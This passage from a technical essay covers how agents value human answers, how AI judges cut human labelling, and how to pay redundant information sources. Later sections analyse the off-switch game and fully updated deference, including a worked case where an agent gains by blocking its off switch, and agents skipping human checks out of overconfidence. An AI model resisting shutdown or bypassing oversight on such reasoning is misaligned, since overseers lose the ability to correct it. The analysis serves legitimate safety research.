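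The study also shows that an agent can't always rely on later corrections to supply missing facts. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, with notes that listed those facts. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact needed to fix it. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out only 7% of the time, so agents tested on such users may learn to expect too much from corrections. Even so, rejections helped. With human operators, the share of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 33% to 8% after revisions. These were mostly smaller tasks. On the 17 larger ones, where a simulated operator gave the feedback, all four models still had average losses of 0.77 to 0.82 after up to two revisions.

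### Human labels beside AI ratings

Developers also buy human answers in bulk, for example to find out what share of a model's outputs are acceptable. AI ratings are much cheaper, and a developer can often get one for every item. The developer then needs to know how many human answers the AI ratings can replace.

Suppose human labels have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with the AI ratings. Here ρ compares the ratings themselves, whereas the earlier formula for the effective number of sources used the correlation between errors. The average of n human labels has variance σ²/n. Now split each human label into the part that a straight-line prediction from the AI rating captures and a remainder. By the definition of correlation, the remainder has variance σ²(1 − ρ²). With unlimited AI ratings, the developer knows the average of the predictable part exactly, and needs human labels only to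 estimate the average remainder. The variance of the final estimate is therefore

σ²(1 − ρ²)/n.

Without AI ratings, the developer would need n/(1 − ρ²) human labels to reach the same precision, so each label used with the ratings is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. If ρ is 0.8, each label is worth about 2.8, and a study that would need 200 human labels without the ratings needs 72 with them. If ρ is 0.5, it needs 150.

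A developer who can choose the precision should cut the number of labels by less than that. If the loss is proportional to the variance and every label costs the same, the best number of labels is proportional to the square root of the variance they have to average out. A correlation of 0.8 reduces that variance to 36% of its original value, so the best number of labels falls to √0.36 = 60% of the original number. A developer who would have bought 200 labels should now buy 120, and gets a more precise estimate for less money.

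The first few human labels are different because they make the AI ratings usable. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by 15 percentage points. The error can go in opposite directions for two models, so uncorrected ratings can rank them in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

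The usual correction is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its basic estimate is

average AI rating on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − AI rating) on the labelled items.

Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers that people have also checked, the judge accepts 82% and the people accept 75%. The judge's acceptance rate is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 73%. If the judge's ratings correlate only weakly with the human labels, this estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version of the method therefore gives the AI ratings a weight that depends on this correlation. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone, but a developer with few labels may choose the weight badly.

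The supply of AI ratings is also finite in practice. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a study needs for a given number of AI ratings. If 200 human labels would be enough without AI ratings and ρ² is 0.70, the study needs about 92 human labels with 400 AI ratings and 65 with 2,000. It needs at least 60 however many AI ratings it has.

These figures depend on knowing the correlation. If the developer estimates ρ² at 0.70 from a small pilot study when it is really 0.50, the design with 65 labels and 2,000 ratings is only as precise as 126 human labels, not the 200 the developer wanted. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low estimate of ρ².

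### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving is small when the judge is no better than the model it is judging. If every score is either right or wrong, and the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more than the evaluated model's score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. AI ratings can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many ratings the developer collects. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same randomly chosen labels if it uses only the scores.

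A judge that usually agrees with the truth does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are wrong, so ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, is only 0.44. Each human label used with this judge is as informative as 1.8 labels without it. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

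In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was better than the judge. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its condition.

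The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label could replace up to four. Large savings are therefore most likely where an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or where the developer can train a specialised judge. Adding more judges of the same kind is less promising, since the 32 judges in Li and colleagues' study matched only 2.3 to 3.8 human answers per item.

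### Choosing which items people check

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested a different correction. It uses human labels to measure how often a judge model accepts correct answers (s) and wrong ones (α). If the judge accepts a share q of all the answers, the judged model's estimated accuracy is (q − α)/(s − α). Each of eight models judged the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. In the best case, with GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels from direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking.

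These results do not contradict the guarantee for prediction-powered inference, because they come from a method that uses human labels differently. Choi and colleagues' method uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With Choi and colleagues' formula, the developer needs 2.9 times as many labels as for a direct check. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.5, so prediction-powered inference with the best weight would need 25% fewer labels than a direct check. The poor results are therefore partly due to the method, and they do not show that the judges' verdicts contain no useful information.

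AI judgments also cost money. For the six successful pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before using the judge saves money. The threshold was about 9 cents for the best pair and $21.55 for the worst. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge has its greatest advantage in precision when about half the answers are right.

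AI output can also help a developer choose which items people should check. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group. The stated confidence was inaccurate, but it still helped separate answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be. With 200 labels spread in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Grouping therefore reduced the error about as much as adding roughly a quarter more labels would have. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points because it used too many labels on small groups.

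Kim's formula shows the same pattern for AI ratings that are better in some areas than in others. Suppose a study covers 500 items where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, and needs the precision that 200 human labels would give. The best plan uses 33 human labels in the first area and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Labeling both areas at the same rate would take about 101.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts which items go to people as labels arrive. It estimates how uncertain the human label is for each new item, given the ratings of several AI judges, and sends uncertain items to people more often. It gives more weight to labels from items it was unlikely to select, so the selection doesn't bias the average. Every item keeps some chance of a human check, and the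 stated confidence level holds even if the judges are biased. The developer can also look at the results after every label and stop once they are precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100, or 26% more.

All these savings apply to estimating averages over many items. An agent that has to act on one item needs to know how much a human answer about that item is worth, and cheap ratings of thousands of others may hardly reduce that value. If the AI rating leaves the options looking almost equally good in a high-stakes decision, a human answer can be worth its full price, even when the developer already has enough labels to estimate the average.

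## Paying several people who know the same thing

An agent should pay at most the conditional value of an answer, but that limit doesn't determine how much its supplier should receive. Suppose two colleagues know the same fact, which is worth 40 to the agent. Each colleague's answer adds nothing once the agent has heard the other's, so both answers have a conditional value of 0. An agent that pays by conditional value would therefore pay neither colleague, even though it learns a fact worth 40.

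This can't last if the fact takes work to learn. Suppose learning it costs each colleague 5. A colleague who expects the other to learn it has no reason to learn it too, and if both expect this, the agent learns nothing. The rule rightly discourages a second colleague from spending 5 to add nothing. But neither can tell in advance whether they will be the only one with the fact and earn 40, or one of two and earn nothing.

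When the sources are complements, the same rule makes the agent pay too much. In the earlier example, the user's reply ("the same version as last time") and the log are worth 50 together and nothing apart. Each has a conditional value of 50, so the agent would pay 100 for information worth 50.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff. Each supplier receives the average amount it adds to what the agent already has, taken over all possible orders in which the suppliers could arrive. Each of the two colleagues adds 40 when first and 0 when second, so each receives 20. The shares for the reply and the log are 25 each. If the agent had to pay for the file in the first document example, the user would receive (40 + 16)/2 = 28 and the file's owner (30 + 6)/2 = 18. The shares always add up to the value of everything together, which is 46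 in the file example.

This split gives people a reason to learn the fact, but it can attract too many of them. If n people know it, each receives 40/n. If learning the fact costs 5, up to eight people can learn it without losing money. Eight people would together spend 40 on a fact that one of them could have learned for 5.

A supplier can also profit by pretending to be several people. If one of the two colleagues reports under two names, the agent sees three identical suppliers and pays 13.33 to each, so the impostor collects 26.67. With ten names, the impostor would collect 36.36.

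Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that the trick works without copying when the sources are complements. If the log's owner splits it into two parts, each useless without the other, the reply and the two parts receive 16.67 each, so the owner's income rises from 25 to 33.33. No rule that pays every reported name its exact Shapley value can prevent this.

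Even sellers of ordinary data can gain by splitting into smaller sellers. Suppose two companies hold two records each, and one record is worth 8, two together are worth 12, three are worth 14 and all four are worth 15. The Shapley value gives each company 7.50. If one company divides its records between two subsidiaries, the subsidiaries receive 8 in total and the other company receives 7. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, remove this advantage by calculating a Shapley value for each record and adding up the values of each company's records. Each company then receives 7.50 however it organises itself. This works for a fixed set of records, but a company could still add copies.

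### Discounting similar answers

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, propose a rule that makes copying unprofitable. The market calculates each seller's Shapley value and multiplies it by

exp(−λ × total similarity to all the other items on sale),

where the similarity of two items runs from 0 to 1. With λ = ln 2, each exact duplicate on the market halves the payment for an item.

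| Rule | Two honest colleagues | Impostor with two names | Honest colleague facing the impostor | Total paid, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 20 each | 26.67 | 13.33 | 40, 40 |
| Shapley value with similarity discount | 10 each | 6.67 | 3.33 | 20, 10 |

The discount makes copying unprofitable, but the market no longer pays out all the money. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous. Suppose two sellers have the same item and one of them adds a copy. The market has to pay the same for each of the three items, so if it pays out the full amount, the seller who made the copy gets two thirds instead of half.

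They also work out which discounts prevent copying. Their condition implies that each exact duplicate must at least halve the payment for an item, so λ = ln 2 is the mildest discount that works. This is harsh on honest people, since five colleagues who each learned the same fact independently would share a total of 2.50. The rule also allows sabotage, because an impostor who copies loses 3.33 while the honest colleague loses 6.67.

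Burnat and Davidson group near-copies into clusters and calculate a Shapley value for each cluster. They tested this on a simulated market with eight data providers. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a provider that spread duplicates across several accounts received 1.74 times its honest payment. With clusters, this fell to 0.96 times. But a provider that divided its data among three accounts without copying anything still received 1.61 times its honest payment, because nothing in the data linked the accounts.

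Clustering the reports doesn't solve the problem of the two colleagues either. All three reports fall into one cluster, and if the agent divides the cluster's value equally among the names, the impostor again gets two thirds. To prevent this, the agent needs to know who is behind each name.

Similarity between reports is also a poor guide to whether people did separate work. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the content of reports cannot in general distinguish copies of one piece of evidence from independent confirmation. In a test with reports written by language models, changing how the reports presented their evidence shifted a duplicate detector's count of separate groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04. Paying less for similar reports can therefore penalise independent witnesses who use the same words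 and miss a copier who paraphrases.

### Paying in order of arrival

An agent that knows which report came first can pay each one for what it adds to the reports before it. The first colleague receives 40 and the second receives 0, whatever names they use. This pays out the full value and leaves nothing to gain from copying. The agent cannot achieve both when anonymous sellers report simultaneously, because it must then treat identical reports alike. However, paying by order means that two people who did the same work may receive very different amounts.

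*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) applies the idea to groups of training data. Its method values the groups in the order people produced them, so a group that duplicates earlier data earns nothing and the original keeps its share. This requires a trustworthy record of which data came first.

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study public contests in which anyone can improve on the best solution so far. They prove that if scores are exact and each improvement is paid for, competitors gain nothing by splitting a contribution or entering under invented names. Rank-based prizes don't guarantee this. In their replay of part of one contest, a competitor could have turned a $6,000 prize into $9,600 by entering under two names.

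Noisy scores weaken the result, because a rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back also pays, on average, for changes that do nothing. In the researchers' tests, a simple check accepted a renamed variable as an improvement 8 times out of 20. They suggest charging a fee for each submission that is at least as large as the average gain from luck.

### Who speaks first

Paying by order also affects when people speak. Chen and Waggoner analyse this in a prediction market, where traders take turns revising a public forecast. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their revised forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, and pays if the revision made the forecast worse.

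Suppose Alice can speak before or after Bob, who has only one turn. Both will have revealed what they know by the end, so the total they earn is fixed. Alice therefore earns the most by speaking when it leaves Bob with the least. The table uses two earlier examples. In the first, Alice has the user's answer and Bob has the file. In the second, each has a 70% report, and a wrong action loses 20.

| Information | Alice earns by speaking first | Alice earns by speaking after Bob | Alice's best choice |
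|---|---|---|---|
| User's answer and file (substitutes) | 40 | 16 | Speak at once |
| Two 70% reports (complements) | 0.50 | 1.05 | Wait |

Chen and Waggoner prove that this holds for any number of traders and any order of turns. If the traders' pieces of information are substitutes, traders reveal them as soon as they can in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing only their own. If the pieces are complements, traders hold them back as long as possible. The theorem uses a strict definition, under which the information must remain substitutes or complements even when a trader reveals only part of it. It also assumes that traders reason perfectly and can infer one another's information from the forecasts. If the information doesn't meet the strict definition of substitutes, immediate disclosure fails to be an equilibrium for at least one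 order of turns.

The same reasoning applies to question-and-answer forums that reward each answer for what it adds. An agent that expects the reports to be substitutes can pay for each one as it arrives. It will get reports early, but it may start a race in which several people pay to learn the same fact. If it expects complements, paying on arrival encourages everyone to wait for someone else to report first. It could instead collect sealed reports by a common deadline and divide the 1.55 equally, or hire the two people as a team. Sealed reports remove the advantage of waiting, but they bring back the problem of false names.

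Zanolini and Le offer another remedy, a royalty for early work that makes later work more valuable. In the second row of the table, the second report adds 1.05 after the first but only 0.50 without it. The first person receives half the difference, or 0.275, from the second person's payment, which leaves each with 0.775, the same as the Shapley split. Calculating the royalty requires measuring the later contribution again without the earlier one, which may be impossible when the later one builds on the earlier. In 24 pairs of mathematical proofs the researchers tested, no later proof worked without the earlier one.

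These schemes also need an outcome to score against, but many questions that people answer for AI developers, such as which of two replies is better, have no outcome that anyone can check. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may end at random after any report. It scores almost all the reports against the last one, which comes from someone who has seen all the others.

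### When an AI has already supplied the answer

Someone who checks an AI's labels has a similar problem to the second colleague, because most of the labels are already correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies how to keep such a person working. Suppose a worker whose effort is e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors, at a personal cost of e²/2. The buyer pays R for each correct label, and the AI is wrong with probability p. Effort raises the worker's expected pay by Rpe, so the worker chooses e = Rp.

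To get half of the AI's errors caught, the buyer must pay 10 per correct label if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Nearly all of this money goes on labels that the AI got right. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to maintain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

Their solution is to plant errors in a random share of the AI's labels and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. With planted errors in 10% of labels and a bonus of 5, the worker again chooses e = 0.5, however accurate the AI is. The average bonus is only 0.25 per label. The method works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

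Even cheap effort may not be worth buying. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, catching half of its errors prevents one wrong label in 200. A bonus of 0.25 per label then costs 50 for each error prevented, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong label costs the buyer more than that.

### When one person's data reveal another's

So far, the suppliers have wanted to sell. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, consider people who would rather keep their information private but whose data overlap. Their model works as follows:

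1. An online platform offers each user a price for their data, which are a noisy measurement of some characteristic of that user.
2. Each user accepts or refuses.
3. The platform uses all the data it has bought to predict every user's characteristic, including those of users who refused.

The "leaked information" about a user is how much the data reduce the expected squared error of the platform's prediction. Each unit is worth 1 to the platform, and the user values the lost privacy at v. Total welfare is therefore the sum of (1 − v) × leaked information over all users, and a leak about a user lowers it if that user's v is above 1.

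A user who refuses to sell can protect only what other people's data haven't already revealed. If r is the variance that remains after the platform has seen everyone else's data, and the noise has variance 1, the lowest price the user will accept is

v × r²/(r + 1).

Suppose two users each have v = 1.5, and their characteristics have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If only one sells, r is 1 and the price is 0.75. If both sell, r falls to 0.595 and the price to 0.33 for each user. The platform can then buy both users' data for 0.67, less than the 0.75 it would pay for one user's data alone.

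Each user then loses privacy worth 0.94 and is paid 0.33. Refusing alone wouldn't help, because the other user's data would still cause 0.61 of that loss. The platform gains 1.25 from the information and the users lose 1.88, so total welfare falls by 0.63. Both users would be better off if neither sold. A joint refusal would also be stable at these prices, but the model assumes that the platform gets the outcome it prefers.

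Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if the data of users with v above 1 are uncorrelated with everyone else's. Otherwise, it can be worse than no market. Suppose the first user's v is 0.5 instead. That user always sells, and the resulting leak about the second user lowers welfare by at least 0.405 × (v − 1), where v is now the second user's. The leak about the first user raises welfare by at most 0.31. Closing the market therefore raises welfare if the second user's v is above about 1.77.

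Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that strips each user's data of anything that would reveal information about others before passing the data on.

The price falls even when privacy isn't at stake, but the welfare loss depends on privacy. If two colleagues both know which version of a document is right, neither suffers when the agent finds out, so a low price mainly affects who gets the money and whether anyone bothers to learn the fact. The welfare loss matters when the answers are about people, for example when an agent asks one employee about the habits of a whole team. Even then, the people whose information leaks don't always lose. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) examines firms that sell their customer records to other firms, which use them to set prices for people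 who never dealt with the seller. Those people gain or lose depending on which side of the pricing threshold they are on.

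## When the human answer is also a check on the agent

The usual rule for valuing a question uses the agent's own probabilities, which is a problem when a person's answer is meant to catch the agent's mistakes as well as supply a missing fact. An agent that asks only when it expects the answer to improve its decision will stop asking once it thinks its other evidence has settled the matter, even though that belief may be a mistake the person would have caught.

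Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2, so taking it is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. A person who saw the proposal first would veto it if it was bad, so the check is worth 6, the expected loss it removes.

The agent then receives a report that favours the action. Two thirds of good actions and one third of bad ones get such a report, so it doubles the odds that the action is good, from 4:1 to 8:1. The chance that the action is bad falls to one in nine, and the check is now worth 30/9 = 3.33. If a check costs 1, the agent should still ask.

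Now three more favourable reports arrive, all copies of the original. They add no information, so the check is still worth 3.33. But an agent that treats all four reports as independent multiplies the odds by 2⁴ = 16 to get 64 to 1. It values the check at 30/65 = 0.46 and skips it, which leaves it 2.33 worse off on average.

People make the same error in experiments on correlation neglect, but here the error also keeps the agent from collecting the evidence that would expose it. If the agent asked, the person would veto one such proposal in nine, but the agent expects one in 65. Because it doesn't ask, it can discover the error only from the losses, which may come late or be impossible to reverse.

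### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an AI agent would let a person stop it. A robot wants to maximise a person's payoff U from some action, but it doesn't know what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait, which leaves the person free to switch it off. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

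Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

In the veto example the two terms are 8 and 6, so Δ, the value of the check, is 6. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning behind the theorem that free information cannot hurt on average.

The incentive to ask can be very small, however. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an AI assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for a user, Alice. If the booking's worth to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Rob would then book without asking if asking reduced the value by more than 0.5, or if Rob would mishear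 more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers.

Neth also argues that real agents may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to look at free information. An agent that thinks there is any chance it will fail to update by Bayes' rule will, in some situations, do best to refuse free information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so an agent would have good reason to think it might fail.

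Suppose the person can also be wrong, and blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability e. In the veto example, waiting is then worth 8 − 14e. Acting without waiting is worth 2, so waiting is better only if e is below 43%. The table shows how this limit falls as evidence for the action builds up.

| Independent favourable reports | Chance the action is bad | Value of an infallible check | Highest human error rate at which waiting pays |
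|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.00 | 43% |
| 1 | 11% | 3.33 | 27% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.76 | 16% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.91 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.46 | 4.5% |

An agent that counts one report four times should use the threshold in the second row of the table, but it uses the one in the last row. It would overrule anyone who was wrong more than 4.5% of the time, when it should defer to anyone who was wrong less than 27% of the time.

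Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Write π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action whose true payoff is U, and π′ for its slope. Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where a correction means that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The first product is large if the robot is very uncertain and the person's choice depends closely on the true payoff. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little doubt about its task and a very unreliable passenger, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other patterns of human error.

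Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations, robots that were more uncertain than their evidence justified deferred more readily but earned less for the person, and the loss was larger when the robots had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the person in the veto example is wrong 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6.6. If old records would show the agent for certain whether the action is good, blocking the switch so that nobody can stop it and then reading the records is worth 8, which is 1.4 more than waiting.

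Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection. An agent that is uncertain about people's values has a reason to let them switch it off, because they know something it doesn't. But it would usually do better to learn those values by watching people and then pursue the values itself. After that, it has no reason to defer. An agent that expects to reach this point also has a reason to resist being switched off now, since that would stop it from acting on what it will learn. In the terms used here, the veto's conditional value, given everything the agent will later observe, is close to zero.

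Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove a link between overlap and deference in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If the person's observations add nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal plan in which the agent never waits for the person. If the agent's observations add nothing to the person's, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits. If each has information the other lacks, it can be best for the agent to act without waiting for even a perfectly rational person.

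In one of their examples, an agent has code that would delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the agent knows whether the code was written for version 1.0 (old code) or version 2.0 (new code). The four combinations are equally likely. Running old code scores 3 on version 1.0 and -1 on version 2.0, running new code scores -5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, and not running the code scores 0. If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which scores 1 on average. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. If the agent can tell the person which code it has, it can leave every decision to them, and the average rises to 2.

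Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that an agent which has learned what people want would serve them worse if they switched it off, so it does them no harm by refusing to be switched off. They see the danger in an agent that has learned the wrong thing. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to write down a starting set of possibilities that would reliably lead an agent to the right values, and that anyone who did would hardly need the switch. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI could treat a protest as evidence about which colour people prefer. Both sides can therefore accept the argument about deference and still disagree about how likely the agent's model is to leave out the truth.

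Some obvious repairs fail. If the agent believes it can't learn anything about people's values by watching them, it has no reason to treat their use of the switch as informative either. If it believes some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if the average were its fixed goal.

### Doubting the model, or requiring deference

An agent can include doubts about its own model in the calculation. Suppose the agent in the veto example gives a 10% chance, before any reports arrive, that all of them will be copies. Copies always agree, so four favourable reports raise this chance to 29%. The odds that the action is good are then 22 to 1 instead of 64 to 1, and the check is worth 30/23 = 1.30. This exceeds the cost of 1, so the agent asks. It would do the same for any initial chance of copying above about 6%.

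This works for errors somebody has thought of. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because the agent will also update on its doubts, and may wrongly conclude that it has resolved them. He wants an agent that treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its reasoning is flawed in a way that further reasoning won't fix, and he knows of no satisfactory way to build one.

The alternative is to make deference a requirement, so that the agent never weighs it against the payoff. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience to commands and a working off switch above the agent's task, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss on either. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about anyone's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts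 updates, and points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to serve the person.

Requirements are hard to specify. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Obedience also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on balance, or do good on balance without accepting correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

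In the veto example, suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time. If the four reports are independent, acting earns 9.38 and deferring earns 8.82, so the requirement to defer lowers the payoff by 0.57, before subtracting the cost of the check. If the reports are copies, acting earns 5.56 and deferring earns 7.67.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Asking people every time may take more attention than they can give. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much less an agent can ask when a single mistake may be irreparable. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding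 catastrophe minus its own.

In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, so that the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help to find the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely gets no help in most sections, so it has to guess. Gulati and colleagues cite the work only for this result, as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe.

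The same paper proves that an agent can do much better under these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed rule from a family that the agent knows, and that family is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes aren't permanent.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. Using the mentor's action from one situation in another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between them.
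- The agent can measure how far its situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor advised the action it is considering.

The regret and the rate of asking can then both fall to zero as T grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards in a world where its actions have permanent effects. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even without resets.

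Their agent asks for two reasons. It asks at random with probability k/T at every step, however confident it is, and it asks whenever its situation is further than a distance ε from any relevant earlier one. For situations described by n numbers, they set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof combines two limits:

- The random questions keep the number of wrong choices to about T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)).
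- The questions about unfamiliar situations keep the harm from each wrong choice to about Lε.

Multiplying the two gives a total harm proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The rate of asking falls slowly. Over a million steps, the agent asks at random 3.2% of the time if one number describes each situation, and 53% of the time if ten numbers do. With ten numbers, it would take 10²² steps to bring the random rate down to 10%. The agent also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do, and it is only about as safe as its mentor. The result therefore doesn't give designers a safe rate to copy, but it does show why confidence alone is a poor trigger for asking, since the guarantee depends on the agent asking some questions even when it is sure.

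### Minimum rates, random audits and worst-case prices

A designer who can't rely on those assumptions can still require some checks regardless of the value the agent assigns to them. The simplest rule is a minimum rate, such as asking a human about at least 5% of decisions. But if the agent chooses which decisions to ask about, it will use the quota on decisions where its confidence is already low, and no one will check the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

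Random audits avoid this if the agent can't control which decisions are selected. They show how often people veto proposals that the agent was sure about. In the veto example, the chance of at least two vetoes in 20 audits is 67% if the four reports are copies, but only 4% if they are independent. Two vetoes are a good reason to start checking every such decision.

A third option is to price the check under the worst correlation that the agent can't rule out. If the four reports might come from only two independent originals, the check could be worth 1.76, so the agent should pay 1 for it. Byun and Wilder apply the same caution to a person who uses an AI model's predictions. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the model's predictions and the truth, γ the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's, and s the share of the variance in the person's own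 estimates that is error. If γ is below δs, the largest reduction in squared error that the person can guarantee is

(δs − γ)² / (variance of the model's predictions).

If γ is half of δs, the guaranteed gain is a quarter of what it would be with unrelated errors. If γ reaches δs, no gain is guaranteed.

The next table compares the rules over 1,000 decisions, each with four favourable reports. The agent also makes other decisions that it is less sure about. Either all the reports are independent, or the four reports for each decision are copies of one another. The person makes no mistakes, and each check costs 1. The figures are gains or losses compared with never checking these 1,000 decisions.

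| Rule | If the reports are independent | If they are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Price each check, assuming independence | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum rate, with the agent choosing | 0 | 0 |
| Random audits of 5% | −27 | +117 |
| Random audits of 5%, then check everything after two vetoes | −62 | +1,547 |
| Price each check, assuming copies | −538 | +2,333 |

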